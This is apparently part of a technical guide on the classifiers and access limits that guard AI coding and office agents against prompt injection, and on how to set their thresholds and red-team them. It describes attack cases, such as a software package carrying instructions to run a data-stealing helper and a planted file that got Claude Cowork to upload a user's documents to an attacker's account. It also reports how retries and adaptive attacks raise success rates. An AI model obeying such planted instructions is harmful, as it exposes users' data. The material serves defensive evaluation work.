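If every block ends the session, even rare false positives will cut many long sessions short. If the classifier blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 200 harmless actions has a 55% chance of ending early (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰). If the main model can retry after a block, the same session needs less than one retry on average. With only the first stage, which blocks 8.5% of harmless actions, it would need an average of 17 retries, close to the limit of 20.

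Retries also help an attacker who has redirected the main model. If the classifier misses each data-theft attempt with an independent 5.7% chance, the chance that at least one gets through is 16% for three attempts and 69% for 20. The true figures should be lower, because attempts in one session are probably similar and the classifier is likely to block most of them for the same reason. A developer can still allow fewer retries for the most harmful actions than for routine ones. Anthropic now has a category of "hard denies", including data theft, which the classifier should never approve even if the user asks.

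Warnings suit the probe because the main model can still read an installation guide that the probe has wrongly flagged. Stripping the flagged text could remove a step from the guide, and the user might not find out until the installation failed. But a warning leaves the main model to decide whether to follow the flagged text, and that is the model the attacker is trying to redirect.

Leaving the decision to the main model can be unreliable. A related system, YoloFS, summarises the changes after each command and lets the main model undo them. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the model undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks. Of the 36 in which it undid nothing, 33 ended in harm. Undoing a command also doesn't help if the command has already sent a password off the computer.

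People approve most of the permission requests they see, so asking a person is less safe than it sounds. Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, and the testers were not told what it measured. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

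The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so careful users may do better. But adding the testers' judgement to auto mode's would have lowered the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%, because they refused just six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed.

People seem to pay more attention when the system asks them less often and about larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. A developer can therefore reserve human approval for a few consequential actions, such as publishing code, and let the classifier handle the rest. Claude Code users can set rules that force a permission request for chosen commands, whatever the classifier decides.

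The system also needs a rule for when the classifier returns no verdict, for instance because its reply is cut off. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code denies the action in that case. This can interrupt harmless work during an outage, but if a missing verdict counted as approval, an attacker who could make the classifier fail would get everything approved.

### What access limits must cover

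In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. In his example, a software package comes with instructions for the assistant to run a helper program before testing. The helper steals data, but the command to run it looks like a normal part of the job. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this, and prefers to run assistants without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

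Access limits don't depend on recognising an attack. A program can't leak a password that isn't in its environment, whether the threat comes from an attacker, a careless user or a mistake by the model. The limits therefore have to cover the harm a classifier can't detect from a command, by restricting what a program can read, where it can send data and what it can destroy.

Restricting where a program can send data takes more than a list of approved addresses. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for general office work, ran in a virtual machine that could connect only to approved addresses, including one of Anthropic's own that the product needs to work. Anthropic learned from an outside report that a planted file could make the assistant upload the user's documents through that address to an attacker's Anthropic account. The system had checked where the data was going but not whose account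 would receive it. Anthropic now rejects requests that don't carry the session's own credentials, and advises developers to treat every function available at an approved address as something an attacker could use.

Cowork can give the assistant permission to read a folder, read and write to it, or read and write without deleting. The last option prevents deletion but not overwriting, so valuable files also need backups. Developers should also protect files that the assistant loads at the start of every session, such as its memory and standing instructions. An injection in one of these files is loaded again in every session, even if the classifier missed it only once.

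Restricting an agent's access can reduce interruptions as well as damage. When Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox that allows changes only inside the project folder and blocks network access by default, permission requests fell by 84%. But many tasks need the network, and someone has to configure each exception. Strong isolation can also hide problems from companies' security software, which couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. The activity logs Anthropic provides instead don't allow live monitoring.

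A developer can have a classifier choose the permissions for each task, but this introduces a new kind of false positive, in which the classifier removes a permission the task needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) compared RoBERTa-large, an encoder trained for this purpose, with Claude Haiku given a few examples. RoBERTa removed at least one needed permission in 21% of tasks, and Haiku did so in 11%. Haiku completed more tasks partly because it granted permissions more freely, which left more risk in place. The paper recommends denying high-risk permissions when in doubt and allowing low-risk ones, so that most mistakes cause a failed task rather than a security breach.

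## Setting the threshold and testing the classifier

A classifier with a low error rate can still raise mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare in real traffic. Suppose a service fetches a million tool results each day, and 100 of them contain an attack. A classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 90 of the attacks and 9,999 of the harmless results, so only 0.9% of the results it flags contain an attack. With the same recall and a false positive rate of 0.05%, it would raise about 500 false alarms, and 15% of the flagged results would contain an attack.

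The share of flags that are real is the classifier's precision. If a share *π* of items are attacks, *R* is the recall and *F* is the false positive rate, then

precision = *πR* / (*πR* + (1 − *π*)*F*).

Developers rarely know the base rate, *π*. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which deals with other kinds of deception, recommends calculating precision for a range of plausible base rates. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for injection detectors, does this for an encoder. The encoder's precision is 89% when 10% of items are attacks, 43% when 1% are, and 7% when 0.1% are. If 100 items in a million are attacks, the same arithmetic gives a precision of about 0.7%.

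If the 10,089 flags in the first example each trigger a second check, the second classifier processes 1% of the traffic. Blocking a task on every flag would instead stop almost 10,000 harmless tasks a day.

### Setting the threshold from a false positive budget

The developer first decides how many false alarms are acceptable. A limit of 500 a day in a million results is a rate of 0.05%. The developer then runs the classifier on a large sample of real traffic without acting on its verdicts, and sets the threshold so that 0.05% of the harmless items score at or above it. In a sample of 200,000 harmless items, the threshold is the 100th-highest score. Finally, the developer runs the classifier at that threshold on a separate set of attacks to measure its recall.

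Real traffic has no labels, but the share of all items flagged is a good first estimate of the false positive rate. In the example above, the classifier flags 0.059% of items when the false positive rate is 0.05%. A person can refine the estimate by reading the flagged items and removing the real attacks. Recall is harder to measure on live traffic because nobody sees the attacks that the classifier misses.

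Measuring a low false alarm rate precisely requires a large sample of harmless items. Five false alarms in 10,000 items is a rate of 0.05%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.016% to 0.12%. With 100 false alarms in 200,000 items, the range narrows to 0.041% to 0.061%.

A public dataset can't replace the service's own traffic for setting the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated their first two designs to the same refusal rate on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but one refused live queries nearly twice as often as the other.

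Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) also start from a target false positive rate in *PromptShield*. They fine-tuned several models to detect injections, and the best had 8 billion parameters. The table applies that model's measured recall to a million tool results that include 100 attacks.

| False positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
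| 0.5% | 88 | 5,000 | 1.7% |
| 0.1% | 65 | 1,000 | 6.1% |
| 0.05% | 48 | 500 | 8.7% |

Reducing the false positive rate from 1% to 0.05% halves the number of attacks caught. The recall figures may be slightly too high because Jacob and colleagues chose the thresholds on their test data. They say they should have used separate validation data and recommend that others do.

A score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean a 90% chance of an attack. A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match the real frequencies, but Biswas shows that the usual measure of calibration can hide serious failures because harmless items dominate the average. As an extreme example, if one item in 10,000 is an attack, a detector that gives every item a score of 0.0001 is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it can't tell attacks from harmless items.

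Developers should look separately at the scores of missed attacks. If most are just below the threshold, accepting slightly more false positives would let developers lower it enough to catch them. If most are near zero, lowering the threshold that far would flag too much harmless text, so the classifier needs more training or a replacement.

### Harmless text that looks like an attack

Some classifiers flag harmless text because it contains words common in attacks. Li and Liu (2024) call this over-defence in *InjecGuard*. *PIDS-Bench* shows how it can arise in a simple classifier that gives each word a weight and adds the weights up. Among security-related terms, the highest weights as signs of an injection went to "tool", "internal" and "disregard", which could easily all appear in a harmless software manual.

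Li and Liu built a test set called NotInject to measure over-defence. They looked for words that ranked much higher by frequency in attacks than in harmless prompts, and had a language model and three people with security expertise remove irrelevant ones. GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless sentences containing one, two or three of the remaining trigger words, and people checked the results. The set has 339 prompts, 113 for each number of trigger words.

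Li and Liu also trained a detector, first called InjecGuard and later renamed PIGuard. The table compares it with other guards on NotInject, on ordinary harmless prompts and on attacks.

| | NotInject prompts flagged | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, first version | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAI's detector | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
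| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| PIGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

The first Prompt Guard caught nearly every attack because it flagged nearly everything. But when Jacob and colleagues counted only its "injection" label, they measured a false positive rate of 2.9%. Testers therefore need to decide in advance which labels count as a flag.

A low false positive rate on NotInject can also be misleading. Llama Guard 3 passed almost all the harmless prompts but missed most of the attacks. In *CourtGuard*, Wu and Maslowski (2025) found an even larger contrast when they used Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini model as a judge. The model classified 99% of their NotInject prompts correctly but caught only 17% of a set of email injections.

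To reduce over-defence, Li and Liu ran the trained PIGuard model on each token in its vocabulary separately. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the model flagged showed a bias. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless examples using these tokens, then retrained the model from scratch with the examples added to its training data. The share of NotInject prompts it flagged fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, and the share of attacks it caught rose from 76.0% to 77.4%.

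Part of the improvement on NotInject may come from a shared writing style, since GPT-4o-mini wrote both the training examples and the test. But false alarms on ordinary prompts also fell, from 18.6% to 14.3%, which suggests a real gain. Li and Liu say that PIGuard beats the best existing open model by 30.8%, and *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives 30.4%. Both figures are relative gains; in the 2024 version, average accuracy over the three tests rose from 63.8% to 83.5%, or about 20 percentage points.

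PIGuard's results depend heavily on the test. WashU, where some of its developers work, reports that it came first in Mozilla AI's comparison of open guardrails. It also did well in the tests by Waibl and colleagues, but Jacob and colleagues found that it caught only 20.4% of injections at a 1% false positive rate. PIGuard's developers trained it on 20 public collections, so it may do better on public attacks, whereas Jacob and colleagues tried to avoid overlap between their test and its training data.

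Newer guards raise fewer false alarms on NotInject, but they still tend to raise more on prompts with more trigger words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that one version of Granite Guardian flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Llama Guard 4 flagged 0% and 2.7%, though the 2.7% is only three prompts.

Activation probes can have the same problem. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tested probes on "clean twins", harmless counterparts of the attack examples, and on harmless look-alikes. A standard probe flagged a median of 80% of the twins and 98% of the look-alikes. When the training data included matched harmless examples, these rates fell to 17% and 11%, and the probe still caught nearly all plain-text attacks. The tests used applications that were also in the training data, so the rates may be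 worse on other applications.

### What repeated attempts do to a miss rate

If each attempt has a probability *p* of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose a classifier misses 5% of attacks and every missed attack works on the main model. An attacker then has a 40% chance of at least one success in 10 tries, 92% in 50 and 99.4% in 100. Keeping that chance below 10% over 100 tries would require a success rate of about 0.1% per try.

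Real attempts aren't independent. A classifier that always gives the same text the same verdict will block an identical attack every time if it blocks it once, and some tasks are much harder to hijack than others. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, guidance from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes a test where staff tried each of five injection tasks 25 times. Repeated attempts raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded on every task.

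An attacker who learns from each failure can also succeed more often than the formula predicts. But for 100 attempts on Claude Opus 4.7, the formula gives a success rate of 9.5%, well above the measured 5% to 6%. Because the formula can be wrong in either direction, developers should measure success after repeated attempts instead of calculating it from the rate for a single attempt.

Failed attempts can also reveal an attacker. At a 5% miss rate, an attacker making independent attempts triggers an average of 19 flags before the first success, so a service that tracks repeated flags can suspend the account. This doesn't help if the attacker tests privately on a downloaded copy of the guard, or plants text on a web page and has no account to suspend.

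### Step 1: hold out whole attack families

Leaving one collection out of training is a stricter test than a random split, and leaving out a whole category can be stricter still. When Fomin left out one collection of plain harmful requests at a time, his probe on Llama 3.1 was 71.1% accurate on the omitted requests. When he left out both such collections together, accuracy fell to 44.6%. For jailbreaks and injections, leaving out the whole category lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point.

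A new dataset can still contain attack families that the classifier saw in training. Jacob and colleagues used different sources and phrases for training and testing, but many attacks in both sets follow the same four templates. Their detector's 94.8% recall at a 1% false positive rate may therefore overstate how well it detects unfamiliar attacks. Developers should also separate training and test attacks by author, as Cunningham and colleagues did when they tested their probe only on exchanges from people whose work they had never used in training.

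A large drop in recall on the omitted family means the classifier has learned particular attacks and doesn't generalise well. The classifier may also rely on an irrelevant detail. AgentDojo, a public test environment for agents, uses the same attacker account throughout each application, such as a single bank account number. A classifier whose score falls when only that number changes has partly learned to recognise the account.

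### Step 2: compare public prompts with new ones

A buyer usually can't control what data a vendor used to train the classifier. The closest substitute is for the buyer to write unpublished attacks specific to the application and pair each one with a similar but harmless input.

Much lower recall on the new attacks at the same threshold is the warning sign. Part of the drop may be due to subtler attacks or a mismatch with the guard's policy, as in Young's study. If the guard flags the harmless twins about as often as the attacks, it is probably reacting to the topic or wording they share.

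### Step 3: test the classifier and the main model together

*BASIS* (2026) points out that most detectors check whether an injection is present, not whether the main model would follow it. The tester should therefore run every attack through the main model with the classifier switched off and compare the results with the classifier's outputs.

| | Main model obeys the attack | Main model ignores the attack |
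|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags it | The classifier prevents harm, if the system acts on the flag | The flag adds no protection |
| Classifier passes it | The attack succeeds | The main model protects the user |

The most useful figure is the percentage of attacks the classifier flags among those that the main model obeys. A classifier could catch 90% of all attacks but only half of these if the two models tend to miss the same attacks.

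CAISI also advises reporting results separately for each injection task. In its tests, attacks often got the agent to download and run a malicious program, which is serious. Attacks that involved stealing files and demanding a ransom succeeded less often, but one success would do far more damage than a harmless email to a stranger. A high success rate on a dangerous task counts as a failed test, even if the average across tasks is acceptable.

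### Step 4: have people who know the defence attack it

The testers should know which classifier the system uses, what policy it enforces and what happens after a flag. They also need enough time to revise attacks that fail. CAISI and UK AISI tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, this way. It resisted known attacks better than its predecessor, and the strongest of them succeeded 11% of the time. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

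The testers developed the new attacks on one random set of user tasks and measured them on another, so the result isn't only due to attacks fitted to particular tasks. The attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, which suggests an attacker doesn't need detailed knowledge of the application. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model now, so the 81% is weak evidence about current models, but the gap between the new and known attacks shows how misleading it can be to test with only known ones.

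Testing a strong model with attacks borrowed from another system can make it look safer than it is. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models and hijacked every model at least once. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the weaker ones, but not the other way around.

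A classifier fails most clearly when a single attack method works across many tasks. A success rate that keeps rising with more attempts is also a bad sign, because it means the testers stopped before reaching the system's limit. Finding no successful attacks means little if the testers had only a few hours. Each of Anthropic's tests of its jailbreak defences took hundreds of thousands of queries.

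### Step 5: compare guards at the same false positive rate

Vendors choose different default thresholds, so their guards' results at those defaults aren't comparable. At its default threshold, the first Prompt Guard caught 22.8% of the attacks in Jacob and colleagues' test and flagged 2.9% of the harmless items. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, it caught 12.8%. Meta had reported 71% at that rate on its own test.

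The table compares detectors at two false positive rates. PromptShield is the name of both the benchmark and the detectors that Jacob and colleagues trained for it.

| | AUC | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, first version | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% |
| PIGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% |
| ProtectAI's detector | 0.705 | 2.0% | 0% |
| PromptShield, 184 million parameters | 0.976 | 43.2% | 31.5% |
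| PromptShield, 8 billion parameters | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% |

AUC is a poor guide here because it averages over all thresholds, including many that flag far too much to be useful. The two PromptShield detectors both have an AUC close to 1, yet the larger one catches about twice as many attacks. PIGuard does better than Prompt Guard at a 1% false positive rate but worse at 0.1%. When the ranking depends on the false positive rate, the buyer should use the result at the rate the service can tolerate.

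These results are also some of the better evidence that size can help. Jacob and colleagues fine-tuned six models on the same examples, and the one with 8 billion parameters did best at every false positive rate they tested. But detection didn't improve steadily with size. At a 1% false positive rate, a model with 223 million parameters caught 70.7% of attacks, more than those with 751 million (55.6%) or 1 billion (67.3%). The amount of training data mattered too, since the largest model caught only 62.0% when trained on 1,000 examples instead of 20,000.

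Some guards return only a verdict, so the tester can't adjust their threshold. The tester can instead measure such a guard's false positive rate and set the other classifiers' thresholds to match it. Fomin did this with Llama 3.1 as a judge, which caught 46.0% of injections and flagged 3.5% of harmless prompts. His probe caught 68.2% of injections at about the same false positive rate.

A guard may also have no usable threshold. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) tested a ready-made detector, LLM Guard, on a set that included deliberately difficult harmless examples. LLM Guard caught none of the attacks at a 1% false positive rate and 0.3% of them at a 5% rate.

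### Step 6: report intervals

If a guard catches 90 of 100 attacks, its true recall on such attacks could plausibly be from 83% to 94% (95% Wilson interval). If it catches 900 of 1,000, the range is 88% to 92%. A guard that misses none of 100 attacks could still have a miss rate of about 3%.

These intervals are valid only if the tests are independent. Ten attempts at each of 50 scenarios give less information than 500 independent tests, because attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. In that case, the tester should calculate the interval from the variation between scenarios.

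A tester can compare two guards by running both on the same attacks and counting only those that one catches and the other misses. Suppose guard A catches 12 attacks that B misses, and B catches three that A misses. If the guards were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 3.5% of the time. A split of eight to seven would give no reason to prefer either guard, even if their advertised scores were very different.

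The test is too small if the confidence interval for an error rate includes both acceptable and unacceptable values. More attacks are needed if the rate of missed attacks is uncertain, and more harmless traffic if the false positive rate is.

### Step 7: retest when either model changes

The developer should retest the classifier after changing the main model, the guard, or the guard's screening prompt or written policy. A new main model may be vulnerable to attacks that failed against the old one, and a new guard may score the same text differently. The retest should start with the false positive rate on recent traffic, because the old threshold may no longer keep it within budget. A shadow deployment is a safe way to measure this.

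Activation probes need particular care when the main model changes. Fomin trained probes on the last layer of two models. The one on Llama 3.1 caught 98.9% of the injections in one collection, but the one on the much larger Llama 3.3 caught only 64.8%. A company that upgraded its main model and assumed a retrained probe would work as well could miss about a third of these attacks.

Rerunning old attacks on a new version shows whether a known weakness has returned, but not whether the version has new weaknesses, so testers also have to repeat the adaptive testing. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have looked like a clear success if CAISI had used only the old attacks.

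Traffic also changes while the models stay the same, for example when a service adds a language or connects to a new tool. Developers should recalculate the false positive rate regularly and read a sample of the flagged items. A sudden rise in flags may come from a new kind of harmless document or from an attack, and developers can't tell which from the flag rate alone.
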